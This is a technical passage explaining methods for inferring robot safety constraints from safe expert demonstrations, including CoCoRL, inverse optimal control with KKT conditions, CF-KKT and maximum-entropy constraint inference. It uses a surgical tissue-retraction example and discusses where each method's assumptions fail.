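The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms. It cannot cover missed failures, because the method is given no examples of failure. In the tissue example, a hospital could use the method to set an alarm that sounds in at most 5% of safe operations, but it would not learn how many tears the alarm would miss.

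### From safe states to safe policies

Support estimation can justify only what the experts did or something very close to it. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method by Lindner and colleagues, can justify more because it infers which policies are safe, instead of which states. It needs safe demonstrations and a list of features, but not the experts' rewards or a model of the dynamics.

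CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature over a run:

f(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t f(s_t, a_t) ].

If a feature is 1 when the tissue is under high tension and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the (discounted) time the policy spends at high tension.

The main assumption is that each safety cost is a weighted sum of the features, c_j(s, a) = φ_j · f(s, a), with unknown weights φ_j. The expected total cost of a policy is then J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations f(π) are equally safe.

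Now take demonstrated policies π_1, …, π_k that all respect the unknown budgets, and a new policy π whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with weights λ_i that are not negative and add up to 1. Then, for every safety cost j,

J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π) = Σ_i λ_i φ_j · f(π_i) ≤ Σ_i λ_i ξ_j = ξ_j.

The safety proof is that each demonstrated policy has a cost of at most ξ_j, so a weighted average of their costs is also at most ξ_j. This holds for every possible set of weights and budgets, so they don't need to be known. The experts must be safe, but they don't need to be skilled.

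The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

### Three surgeons and four new policies

Suppose three surgeons hold back tissue safely, and two features describe how they do it: the average number of seconds at high tension and the average number of seconds near a vessel, without discounting. Their policies come out at (2, 6), (6, 2) and (2, 2). The convex hull is a triangle, and a policy lies inside it if it meets three conditions:

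- at least 2 seconds at high tension,
- at least 2 seconds near the vessel,
- at most 8 seconds of the two combined.

A robot policy at (4, 4) is safe because it lies halfway between (2, 6) and (6, 2). To check this, suppose a second of high tension is three times as bad as a second near the vessel. The surgeons' weighted totals are then 12, 20 and 8. All three demonstrations are safe, so the budget must be at least 20, and the robot's total is only 16. The robot's policy also stays within the budget under any other weights.

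CoCoRL does not certify the new policy at (5, 5) as safe. If a second of either kind is equally bad, the surgeons' costs are 8, 8 and 4, and the budget might be exactly 8. The new policy's cost of 10 would then exceed the budget.

CoCoRL does not certify (1, 1) either, although it involves less tension and less time near the vessel than any of the surgeons' policies. This is because the hidden costs could have either sign. For example, the tissue might have to be under tension for at least 2 seconds to stop a small bleed. All three surgeons follow that rule, but the policy at (1, 1) breaks it. If engineers know that more of either feature can never make an operation safer, they can rule out such cases and add every policy that has less of both features than some policy in the triangle, including (1, 1).

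Each of the triangle's three sides is a linear safety cost with a budget. Lindner and colleagues use this to turn the hull into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which a standard program can solve for any new reward. The number of inferred constraints can differ from the number of true ones.

The hull is convex in the features of policies, not in physical space. Suppose one surgeon moves an instrument around a vessel on the left and another on the right. The average of their two paths runs through the vessel. CoCoRL averages policies instead, so the midpoint is a robot that picks left or right at random, with equal probability, before each operation. If one feature is time spent inside the vessel, both surgeons and this robot score 0. A robot that follows the middle path scores more than 0, so it falls outside the hull.

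### How large the hull is, and how fast it grows

Without further assumptions, no policy outside the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For any such policy, Lindner and colleagues construct a decision problem in which all the demonstrations are safe and optimal but that policy is unsafe. They do this by using the sides of the hull as the true constraints. In the surgeons' case, a hidden limit of 8 seconds in total is consistent with everything they did.

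If we assume that each expert was exactly optimal for some reward that is linear in the features, we can prove some policies unsafe, but the results can be odd. If the surgeon at (2, 2) had the best safe policy for such a reward, and the other two policies were not both just as good under it, then the reward must fall as high tension or time near the vessel increases. A policy at (1, 1) would have scored better still, so if it was possible, some constraint must forbid it. The assumption thus rules out the gentlest policy as unsafe while leaving (5, 5) undecided. This proof depends on the surgeon never overlooking a better option.

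Optimality also tells us how quickly the hull fills the true safe set. That set is a flat-sided shape, and a linear reward is always highest at one of its corners. Once the demonstrations include the corner that is best for a new task, CoCoRL finds a policy as good as the best safe one. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' tasks, and the safe set has N corners, the probability of falling short is at most δ after

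k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrated policies. For 10 corners and δ = 10% this gives 459 policies, and for 100 corners about 6,900. The number of corners can itself grow quickly as features are added.

Lindner and colleagues prove a similar result for experts who are only approximately optimal, choosing better policies more often than worse ones. Their formula for the number of demonstrations required has little practical use, since it gives more than two billion for two features, ten corners, γ = 0.9, δ = 10% and moderately rational experts (β = 1 in the paper's notation). The proof also treats the probability density at a corner as the probability of landing exactly on it, but that probability is zero if policies vary continuously. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that the hull keeps growing towards the corners as demonstrations accumulate.

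All of this assumes that f(π) is known exactly, but f(π) is an average over many runs and a recording shows only one. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough runs of each policy, the safety cost will probably exceed its budget by no more than a small amount ε. The number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. It also grows with the length of the task, but only logarithmically with the number of policies and constraints. In surgery, the difficult part is getting repeated runs of the same policy, since a hospital may have only a handful of recordings of each surgeon doing a given task.

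A stricter alternative is to keep only the policies that lie in the hull for every value the true averages could take within their margins of error. This restores exact safety with high probability, but wide margins may rule out every policy.

### Why a learned reward can permit unsafe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues also prove two propositions against the obvious alternative of inferring a reward from the experts and using it in place of the constraint. Both use the same example, with one state and two actions. Each action may be used at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to use each exactly half the time. The actions could represent a robot holding tissue at one of two points, where it must not load either point more than half the time.

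To explain this behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning has to reward the two actions equally, because otherwise the expert would do better by always choosing the one with the higher reward. But if the rewards are equal, the unsafe policy of always choosing the first action is also optimal. Every reward that could explain the expert therefore has unsafe optimal policies. This happens because an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may not.

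An algorithm that splits ties evenly would avoid this failure. The problem in the other proposition is harder to avoid. It arises when several tasks share a penalty that is added to each task's own reward. Suppose the two actions earn rewards of 1 and 1 in one task, and 0 and 1 in another. For the 50:50 policy to be optimal in the first task, both actions must carry the same penalty. For it to be optimal in the second, the second action's penalty must be larger by 1. No single penalty can meet both conditions, even though the constraint is identical in both tasks and both rewards are known.

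### Gridworlds and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could enter only to a limited extent, running each experiment with 100 random seeds. They compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning and with an idealised imitator, which stored the demonstrated policies perfectly and picked the best one for each new reward.

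The experiments covered three settings: the same kind of task as in the demonstrations, new goals, and new dynamics. For the new dynamics, the demonstrations came from grids in which the agent moved randomly 20% of the time, and the test grids had no such randomness. CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings and approached the best safe performance as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods tested learned safe policies, including one that knew the experts' true rewards.

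The imitator performed exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. A linear reward is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration, so CoCoRL can do no better than the best demonstrated policy as long as rewards are linear in the features and the dynamics stay the same. When the dynamics changed, the old policies visited the restricted cells at different rates, and the imitator became unsafe. CoCoRL instead keeps the limits on the features and searches for a new policy that respects them. The safety proof still applies because it does not depend on the dynamics, although the new environment may have no policy that fits inside the old hull.

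The second test was a simulated four-way intersection with other cars, with five random seeds for each setting. The synthetic demonstrations came from drivers with different goals and different preferences for speed and steering. The constraints limited speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car instead stood still before the intersection, which is safe but yields no reward. The team supplied this fallback by hand. The hull might not have certified it, for the same reason that it does not certify the policy at (1, 1).

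In one transfer test, the demonstrators only turned left or right and the car had to drive straight on. In another, the other cars drove defensively during the demonstrations and aggressively in the test. CoCoRL remained safe in both. The imitator scored higher than CoCoRL when the test matched the demonstrations, since it didn't have to search for a policy. But it performed much worse on the new task, because none of its stored policies went straight, and it was unsafe among aggressive drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, which also reduce the reward, but it broke the speed and distance limits when doing so increased the reward. It broke them more often on the new task, probably because the penalty it had learned was no longer the right size, as in the second proposition.

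The driving results depend on a favorable choice of features. For simplicity, the team built the hull from only four features, which were exactly the four events that the true constraints limited. With irrelevant features included, the method would need more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that those features are harmless. Tests in a simpler setting support this, since the number of demonstrations needed rose with the number of features but barely rose with the number of constraints.

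### Where the assumptions can fail

A single unsafe demonstration can wrongly enlarge the safe region. If a fourth surgeon operates at (8, 8), and this is dangerous, the hull expands to include it. CoCoRL then certifies the policy at (5, 5) as safe because it lies halfway between (2, 2) and (8, 8). A one-class support vector machine is less sensitive to unsafe demonstrations because it discards some outliers, but it may also discard rare safe states.

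Surgeons often make errors in recorded demonstrations. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li et al., 2021) reviewed JIGSAWS video gesture by gesture and found execution errors in 46% of the 750 suturing gestures and 31% of the 513 needle-passing gestures. Most were minor, such as needing several attempts, and surgeons dropped the needle only three times in each task. Whether these errors matter depends on the constraint being learned. For example, about a fifth of the suturing gestures break the rule that a tool must stay in view. Errors were related to skill, so using only expert recordings would help, but there would be fewer of them.

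**Known features and linear costs.** Suppose high tension is dangerous only while the instrument is near the vessel, and the three surgeons never combined the two. A robot could spend 4 seconds doing both at once. Its features would be (4, 4), so CoCoRL would certify it even though every surgeon avoided that combination. The true cost depends on the two occurring together, which no weighted sum of the two features can express. Adding a third feature, seconds of both at once, solves the problem if someone thinks to include it. The surgeons then score 0 on it and the robot scores 4, which puts the robot outside the hull.

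When there are finitely many states and actions, one can avoid choosing features by giving every state-action combination its own, which makes any safety cost linear in the features. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) argue that this is practical only for small problems. They instead use features of individual states and actions, and enclose the demonstrated values in boxes with a decision tree. The main advantage of this method is that people can read the result as a list of rules. In simulated highway traffic, cars that followed the learned rules crashed and left the road less often than cars trained with a hand-designed reward.

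Reading the rules also reveals mistakes. The method learned a minimum speed of 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, from recordings of German motorways. This is a lower boundary like the one in the tissue example. A car that brakes for a traffic jam would break this rule, and one that obeyed it could kill someone. The recordings evidently contained too little slow traffic for the method to learn that driving slowly can be safe.

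Baert and colleagues also wrongly claim that their safe set is convex because it is a union of convex boxes. A union of convex sets need not be convex, since a point midway between two separate boxes lies in neither. CoCoRL's safety proof therefore does not apply to their method. Other researchers use flat-sided regions like CoCoRL's hull but build them in the latent space of a learned model, so nobody has to choose the features by hand.

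CoCoRL limits only average costs, so it can still allow the rare catastrophes that worry Beuret. The limits can also be loose. In the driving experiment, a policy counted as safe if the car was in a collision in no more than 5% of time steps.

CoCoRL can enforce a hard limit if someone includes a feature that counts violations of it. For example, if one feature is the number of steps above 3 newtons and every surgeon in the recordings scores 0, then every policy in the hull also scores 0, and the robot practically never pulls harder than 3 newtons. This is the same force limit that the simpler method gives by drawing a line at the strongest recorded pull. Counting steps above 2.9 newtons instead would let the robot pull harder than 3, because some surgeons exceeded 2.9 and the feature does not record by how much.

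## Reading constraints from the better options an expert passed over

Safe recordings alone give only a lower bound on a limit. To get an upper bound, we have to assume something about why the experts stopped where they did. A common assumption is that each expert was optimal, meaning they did as well on the task objective as the rules allowed. Under this assumption, any physically possible trajectory that would have done better than the expert's must break a rule.

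Suppose a surgeon clears the view in 10 seconds with a 3-newton pull, and a 4-newton pull would have taken 8 seconds. If the surgeon only wanted to save time, a 4-newton pull must be against the rules. Since the surgeon used 3 newtons, that force is allowed, and the limit lies between 3 and 4 newtons.

This conclusion depends on having the correct task objective, because a surgeon who also cared about something else might have had another reason to pull gently. It requires dynamics accurate enough to predict the 8 seconds, and a list of the limits we already know about. If the instrument cannot pull at 4 newtons, we learn nothing about the tissue from a gentler pull. The surgeon must also have been skilled enough to find and use the faster option.

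We can loosen the last requirement by assuming only that the surgeon is at most 25% slower than the best safe option. The best safe time could then be as low as 10/1.25 = 8 seconds, so only trajectories that take less than 8 seconds must be unsafe. The 4-newton pull takes exactly 8 seconds, so it might be the best safe option, and we can't infer whether it is safe. A 5-newton pull that took 7 seconds would still have to be unsafe.

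### From faster trajectories to forbidden states

Chou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm in 2018. It takes safe demonstrations, the task objective, the dynamics and the known limits on the robot's movements. For each demonstration, it searches for trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the dynamics and known limits, and do better on the task objective.

To find them, the algorithm treats a whole trajectory as a single point in a space with many dimensions, one for every state variable and action at every time step. The better trajectories form a region of this space, which the algorithm explores by hit-and-run sampling:

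- It starts from a point in the region and picks a random direction.
- It works out how far it can go forwards and backwards along that line without leaving the region.
- It jumps to a random point on that stretch of the line and starts again.

After enough jumps, the samples spread evenly over the region. The time this takes depends heavily on the dynamics. In the journal version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), sampling 300,000 trajectories took 11.5 minutes for a point that can move in any direction. For a simulated car with a limited turning rate, sampling 10,000 trajectories took two hours.

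Each sampled trajectory must break the unknown constraint in at least one state, but that could be any of its states. To narrow this down, the algorithm also changes short pieces of a demonstration and keeps the rest. If it changes only one state and the result is better than the demonstration, the new state must be unsafe. This works for objectives that add up over time, such as duration or path length, because improving one piece improves the whole.

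The next step combines the safe and unsafe trajectories. The algorithm divides the space of possible states (or of a feature such as force) into cells z_1, …, z_G and gives each cell a value O(z_i), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

Σ O(z_i) = 0 over the cells that each demonstration visits,

Σ O(z_i) ≥ 1 over the cells that each better trajectory visits.

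This is an integer program, and good general solvers exist for such problems. If the recordings cover every force up to 3 newtons, and a faster pull visits only those cells and the one from 3 to 4 newtons, that last cell must be unsafe.

Usually many assignments satisfy both conditions. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, the algorithm takes each unvisited cell in turn, marks it as safe and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This guarantee can be slightly wrong at the true boundary, where the algorithm may mark a whole cell as unsafe when part of it is safe. In the journal version, Chou and colleagues prove that the error is no larger than the radius of a cell when time advances in discrete steps.

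A small example shows how much the better trajectories add. An expert crosses a five-by-five grid by the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped forbidden region. With 25 cells that can each be safe or unsafe, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible constraints. Chou and colleagues counted how many of them remain after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Constraints that fit the safe paths | Constraints that also fit the inferred unsafe paths |
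|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited. Each could be safe or unsafe, so the demonstrations alone allow 2^8 = 256 possibilities. The inferred unsafe paths settle six of these cells. For the other two, they show only that at least one is unsafe, which leaves three possibilities. More demonstrations would not help, because no start and goal have a shorter path that goes through just one of the two cells.

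The method can do better when the constraint depends on a single feature. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground and would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The team divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. A force limit has the same form, if someone has already identified force as the right feature.

### Why only the outer shell can be learned

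Even with unlimited demonstrations, this method cannot identify every unsafe state. Suppose forces above 3 newtons are unsafe and the force can change by at most half a newton per time step. A pull that rises from 2.9 to 3.4 newtons and drops back to 2.9 contains only one unsafe state, so we can prove that 3.4 newtons is unsafe. But a pull that reaches 5 newtons must pass through other forces above 3. Those forces are enough to explain why the surgeon avoided the pull, so we cannot prove that 5 newtons is itself unsafe.

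Chou and colleagues prove this in general. If a state can move by at most Δx in one time step, then every state that the method can guarantee unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. To conclude that one state in a trajectory is unsafe, we must know that all the others are safe, including the ones just before and after it, so the unsafe state is at most one step from a safe one. Shorter time steps make the shell thinner, and in continuous time only the boundary remains.

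A complete shell would be enough for many purposes, because a robot that moves at most Δx per step cannot reach the interior without landing in the shell first, but a robot that can take larger steps could jump over it. The learned shell also tends to have gaps. If the objective is path length, for example, a straight path has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence about the space beside it. In the 2018 experiments, this left much of the unsafe set undetected along its long straight edges.

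If we know the shape of the constraint, we can prove that points beyond the shell are unsafe too. For example, if the rule has the form "no more than L newtons", proving 3.4 newtons unsafe also proves 5 newtons unsafe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with shapes such as boxes and solves for their edges. This also avoids the exponential growth in the number of grid cells as dimensions are added.

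If the constraint's shape is unknown, the 2019 method starts with one box and adds more until they fit the data. The guarantees hold if the method uses at least as many boxes as the true constraint needs, but can fail if it uses fewer. Chou and colleagues tested the method on a U-shaped region, which takes three boxes. Two boxes could explain the first two demonstrations, and the method wrongly marked some safe states as unsafe. The third demonstration ruled out the two-box explanation. No amount of data can prove that the method is using enough boxes, because part of the constraint may lie far from every demonstration.

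Both papers also use demonstrations from people, who are not exactly optimal. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues counted a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the driver's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. The 2019 paper uses the same 90% cut-off for people who steered a robot arm in virtual reality, and its method finds the constraint that explains as many of the better trajectories as possible, without having to explain them all. This worked well with five demonstrations, though it slightly overestimated the unsafe set. For the surgeon who took 10 seconds, a 90% cut-off would count only pulls under 9 seconds, so the 8-second pull would still be evidence of a limit.

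### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Sampling better trajectories is slow and requires an exact task objective to determine which ones are better. We can instead look for signs of a constraint in the demonstration itself. A ball at rest on a hillside would roll down unless something held it there, so we can infer a fence at that spot even if we cannot see one.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea mathematically. Under mild technical assumptions, they hold at any solution that small changes cannot improve without breaking a constraint. Let T(F) be the time that the surgeon needs with a force F, and let L be the unknown limit. The conditions are:

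- F ≤ L: the surgeon obeys the limit.
- λ ≥ 0: the limit can push back against a stronger pull, but it cannot push the surgeon towards one.
- λ(F − L) = 0: the limit pushes back only if the surgeon is touching it.
- T′(F) + λ = 0: the push from the limit exactly cancels the gain from pulling harder.

Here T′(F) is the slope of T, the change in time per extra newton. If time falls steadily from 10 seconds at 3 newtons to 8 seconds at 4, the slope is −2 seconds per newton. The last condition then gives λ = 2. Since this is not zero, the third condition requires F = L, so the limit is exactly 3 newtons.

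Now suppose 3 newtons was enough to open the view, so pulling harder would save no time. The slope and λ are then both zero, and L can be any value from 3 upwards. With these conditions, we can tell a surgeon who was held back by a rule from one who had no reason to pull harder, which we can't do from safe recordings alone.

The multiplier λ is the time the surgeon would save if the limit rose by 1 newton. This saving can differ between tasks even when L is the same, so a penalty learned from one task may be too small for another. Chou and colleagues demonstrate this with a path planner that is given the obstacle's location and learns only the size of the penalty for entering it. A penalty of 0.15 per time step reproduced both demonstrations, but the planner sometimes cut through the obstacle when given new starts or goals.

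### When the task objective is only partly known

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use the KKT conditions in reverse, taking the demonstrations as given and searching for constraint parameters, such as L, for which suitable multipliers exist. As before, a state is guaranteed unsafe if the conditions have no solution in which it is safe.

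The same search can include unknown weights in the task objective. Suppose the surgeon also prefers to be gentle and considers each newton of force as bad as γ extra seconds. The last condition becomes −2 + γ + λ = 0, so λ = 2 − γ. If we know only that γ lies between 0 and 1, λ is at least 1 and the limit is still exactly 3 newtons. If γ could be as high as 2, λ could be zero, and we can no longer infer any limit because the surgeon may only have been trading speed against gentleness.

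How much we can infer about the constraints therefore depends more on which motives we can rule out than on how many unknowns there are. Chou and colleagues give an example in which a point moves around a box. With 20 unknown weights that all had to penalise longer paths, the method recovered the box exactly. With only two unknown weights that could also be negative, it recovered none of it, because an expert who wanted to take the longest path would have made the same detours with no box there.

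The KKT conditions are also easier for an expert to satisfy, because they require a demonstration to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. A surgeon who approaches the tissue from the left might satisfy them even if approaching from the right would be much faster. But a locally optimal demonstration contains less information. In one of the paper's examples, assuming global optimality proves a whole area unsafe, but assuming only local optimality proves nothing unsafe, because an obstacle as thin as a line would block small improvements.

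Sampling from globally optimal demonstrations can in theory always reveal at least as much about the constraints as the KKT method, but nobody can sample every better trajectory, and the KKT method did better on complicated robots. From five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality, it recovered all 15 parameters of the constraints on a robot bartender, including how close the arm may come to a customer. From six synthetic demonstrations of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, it inferred constraints with 23 unknown parameters, given only that each weight in the task objective lay between 0.01 and 3.

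When demonstrations are imperfect, the method looks for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. The guarantee then no longer holds, because nobody knows in general how wasted time translates into a violation of those conditions. The method also needs equations for the dynamics, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. Neither exact equations nor a perfect simulator exists for living tissue.

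### Learning the dynamics and imagining better options

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method that must be given the reward but learns everything else from safe expert demonstrations. It does not require known dynamics or a known shape for the constraint.

They first tested learned dynamics on their own, with constraints of a known shape and one unknown number. A neural network learned the dynamics from a single expert trajectory, and the KKT conditions supplied the number:

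| Simulated robot | True value | KKT estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 |
| Swimmer, squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| HalfCheetah, lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt, lowest allowed position | −3.0 | −2.05 |

Three estimates are close, but the one for BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot, is off by almost a third. Zhang and colleagues note that its demonstration fits the KKT conditions less well, which suggests that it was further from optimal. The estimated constraint has to allow every demonstrated position, so the robot cannot have gone below −2.05 in the recording. It apparently stayed well away from the true limit, and the method mistook the point where the robot turned back for the limit. Demonstrations from a surgeon who never goes near the limit would lead to the same error.

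When the shape is unknown, CF-KKT represents the constraint by a neural network ĉ(x, u), which should be positive for unsafe combinations of a state x and an action u. To get examples of unsafe behaviour, it imagines them:

- It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
- It makes 64 copies of the expert's actions and adds random noise to each.
- It uses the learned dynamics to predict what would happen in each copy, and also what would happen with the expert's own actions.
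- It keeps the copies that score better than the expert's actions.

The score of a copy is

J = Σ_h γ^h r(x_h, u_h) + γ^H V(x_H),

where h runs from 0 to H − 1, H is the number of steps (24), r is the reward, γ is now the discount factor, and V(x_H) estimates how much reward the expert could still earn from the final state. Without V, the method would keep copies that gain a little now and lose more later. A surgeon could save a second by yanking the tissue aside, for example, only to spend a minute finding the view again.

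A short proof supports this selection rule. Suppose the expert is globally optimal, the learned dynamics are exact, and V is the best reward that can be safely earned from the final state. Then any copy that scores better than the expert must break the constraint in at least one of its 24 steps. Otherwise, following the copy for 24 steps and then continuing in the best safe way would give a safe trajectory that beats the expert, which is impossible if the expert is optimal. If there is no safe way to continue, V is minus infinity and the copy cannot score better than the expert.

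None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, although actions can range only from −1 to 1. If the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the noisy actions end up at one of the extremes, where a dynamics model trained only on expert behaviour may be inaccurate. The learned V is also never minus infinity, so CF-KKT can keep a copy that is safe for all 24 steps but leads to an unavoidable accident afterwards.

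Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the selected copies against the true constraints, which they had hidden from the method. Depending on the robot, between 92% and 100% of the copies contained a violation. This is encouraging, but the check covered only states that the model predicted, which the real robot might not have reached.

The proof shows only that at least one step in each selected copy is unsafe. But CF-KKT trains the network to make the average of ĉ over the whole copy clearly positive, which can also raise ĉ for safe states. On the five robots in the main test, 75% to 100% of the states in the selected copies were unsafe.

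To make the network fit the expert data, training also penalizes it for marking an expert state as unsafe, placing expert states too far inside the safe region, or violating a simplified version of the KKT conditions that treats each time step separately. The full conditions link neighbouring time steps, and training with them either failed numerically or produced robots that earned little reward. The simplified version is therefore useful for training, but it lacks the guarantees of the 2020 method.

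Both parts are necessary. With the imagined copies alone, the network ranked states well by danger but classified every state in the test data as unsafe, so robots trained with it achieved almost nothing. When it used only the KKT part, it was too permissive on four of the five robots and was usually no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones.

### How CF-KKT compares with ICSDICE

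The main baseline is ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan, Liu and colleagues. It also learns from fixed recordings, but it needs runs by worse policies as well as the expert's, and some of those runs may break the constraint. In surgery, that would mean collecting recordings of operations that may have harmed the patient.

The first comparison used four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions by dividing the area in both by the area in either, so 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. To put the methods on the same scale, the team counted each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe. The result therefore shows how well each method ranks positions, but not whether it would have put the boundary in the right place by itself.

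A path planner using the CF-KKT maps spent between 4% and 9% of its time inside the true obstacles, compared with 14% to 21% using the ICSDICE maps. Some of these violations came from the planner itself, which clipped corners in three of the mazes even with the true map. But in the maze with a round obstacle, it had no violations with the true map and 8% with the CF-KKT map.

The second comparison used five simulated walking robots, each with a rule that the reward did not mention. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 time steps, over ten repetitions:

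| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah, limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT did best on the Ant, where the reward favours forward speed and the rule limits it, so every attempt to earn more reward runs into the constraint. This does not fully explain the result, because the Walker has the same kind of rule and still broke it in 7% of time steps. The improvement on HalfCheetah could be due to chance, because results varied so much between repetitions.

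The reductions are large for a method that learns its constraint from less data, all of it safe. However, to compare the methods on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues trained every robot's walking policy on the mixed recordings as well as the safe ones, after using the learned constraint to filter out steps that looked unsafe. A hospital with only safe recordings would have to train its robot another way. Even the best result in the table, about three violations per 1,000 steps, would be far too many if each violation could tear an organ.

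CF-KKT also requires a known reward, which is another obstacle to using it in surgery. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five robots, including from 54.3 to 133.5 on HalfCheetah. Violations fell again when the network was also trained to match the slopes of the true reward, but calculating those slopes requires already knowing the reward.

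### Are surgeons optimal?

Chou and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect nearly optimal demonstrations from people, because they are not always experts at the task. Surgeons are experts, but they still waste time, for example when they need several attempts at a gesture, as in the practice recordings that Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed. A run without the extra attempts would be faster and just as safe, but someone applying the optimality argument would conclude that it was forbidden.

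Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much allowance to make for suboptimal demonstrations. If a surgeon does the same task safely in 10 seconds one day and 13 the next, the slower run took at least 30% longer than necessary. With a 30% allowance, the 13-second run is evidence only against trajectories that take less than 10 seconds. The allowance may need to be larger, since the faster run may not have been optimal either. In the tissue example, a 25% allowance was enough to remove the evidence against a 4-newton pull.

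Random slips are the easier problem because they differ from run to run. If one surgeon fumbles and another does not, the second recording shows that the faster option is safe. Habits are harder to detect because surgeons who trained together may share them. If everyone at a hospital learned to lift this tissue from the left, although lifting from the right is quicker and equally safe, no recording would contradict the inference that the right side is forbidden. A pause to let an assistant catch up could look like a speed limit, and a customary safety margin would look like the limit itself, as it apparently did with BlockedAnt.

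Surgeons also have aims besides speed, such as keeping a steady view or reducing strain on their hands. If the task objective omits any of their aims, the robot can infer a false constraint. Most of these mistakes make the robot too cautious, which is better than not cautious enough but can still be dangerous. For example, if surgeons habitually release tissue slowly, the robot may infer that it must never let go quickly, even when the tissue starts to tear.

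The optimality argument is therefore most convincing when the rejected option was much better, the expert clearly knew about it, and experts from different places all avoided it. Passing up a small saving of time is weak evidence of a constraint, and an algorithm that treats every missed improvement as proof will give it too much weight. Probabilistic methods instead assume that experts choose better options more often than worse ones, so a large missed gain is stronger evidence than a small one.

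## Fitting a constraint that explains the expert's choices

Scobee and Sastry turn this assumption into a score for constraints. They use the maximum entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert never follows a forbidden trajectory and follows an allowed trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z.

R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory τ. β sets how reliably the expert picks trajectories with higher reward. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the expert gets closer to optimal. Z is the sum of exp(β R(τ)) over all allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

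Forbidding a trajectory removes it from Z, which makes all the others more probable. A constraint therefore makes the demonstrations more likely if it forbids probable trajectories that nobody took, but it makes them impossible if it forbids any trajectory that was demonstrated. The method looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

### Four paths and one forbidden cell

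Suppose four equally good paths lead to a goal, and two of them pass through a cell X. Five experts each take one of the two paths that avoid X. Without a constraint, each path has a probability of 1/4, so the five demonstrations have a probability of (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024. If X is forbidden, only two paths remain and the probability rises to (1/2)^5 = 1/32, which is 32 times as high.

The odds that X is forbidden also depend on how likely this was before the demonstrations, so they are not necessarily 32 to 1. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally likely beforehand. If we instead know that only one cell in a hundred is forbidden, the same evidence raises the probability that X is forbidden from 1% to about 24%.

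With a single demonstration, forbidding X raises the demonstration's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, but forbidding all three of the other paths raises it to 1. The strictest constraint that still allows the demonstrations always fits best, so a program that can choose any constraint will forbid everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. Two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would. For any number of constraints, the method removes more than 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

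They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often trajectories occur in the demonstrations with how often the model predicts them. Adding a constraint reduces the divergence by log(Z before / Z after). With a threshold of 0.1, they therefore accept any constraint that removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability, however many demonstrations there are.

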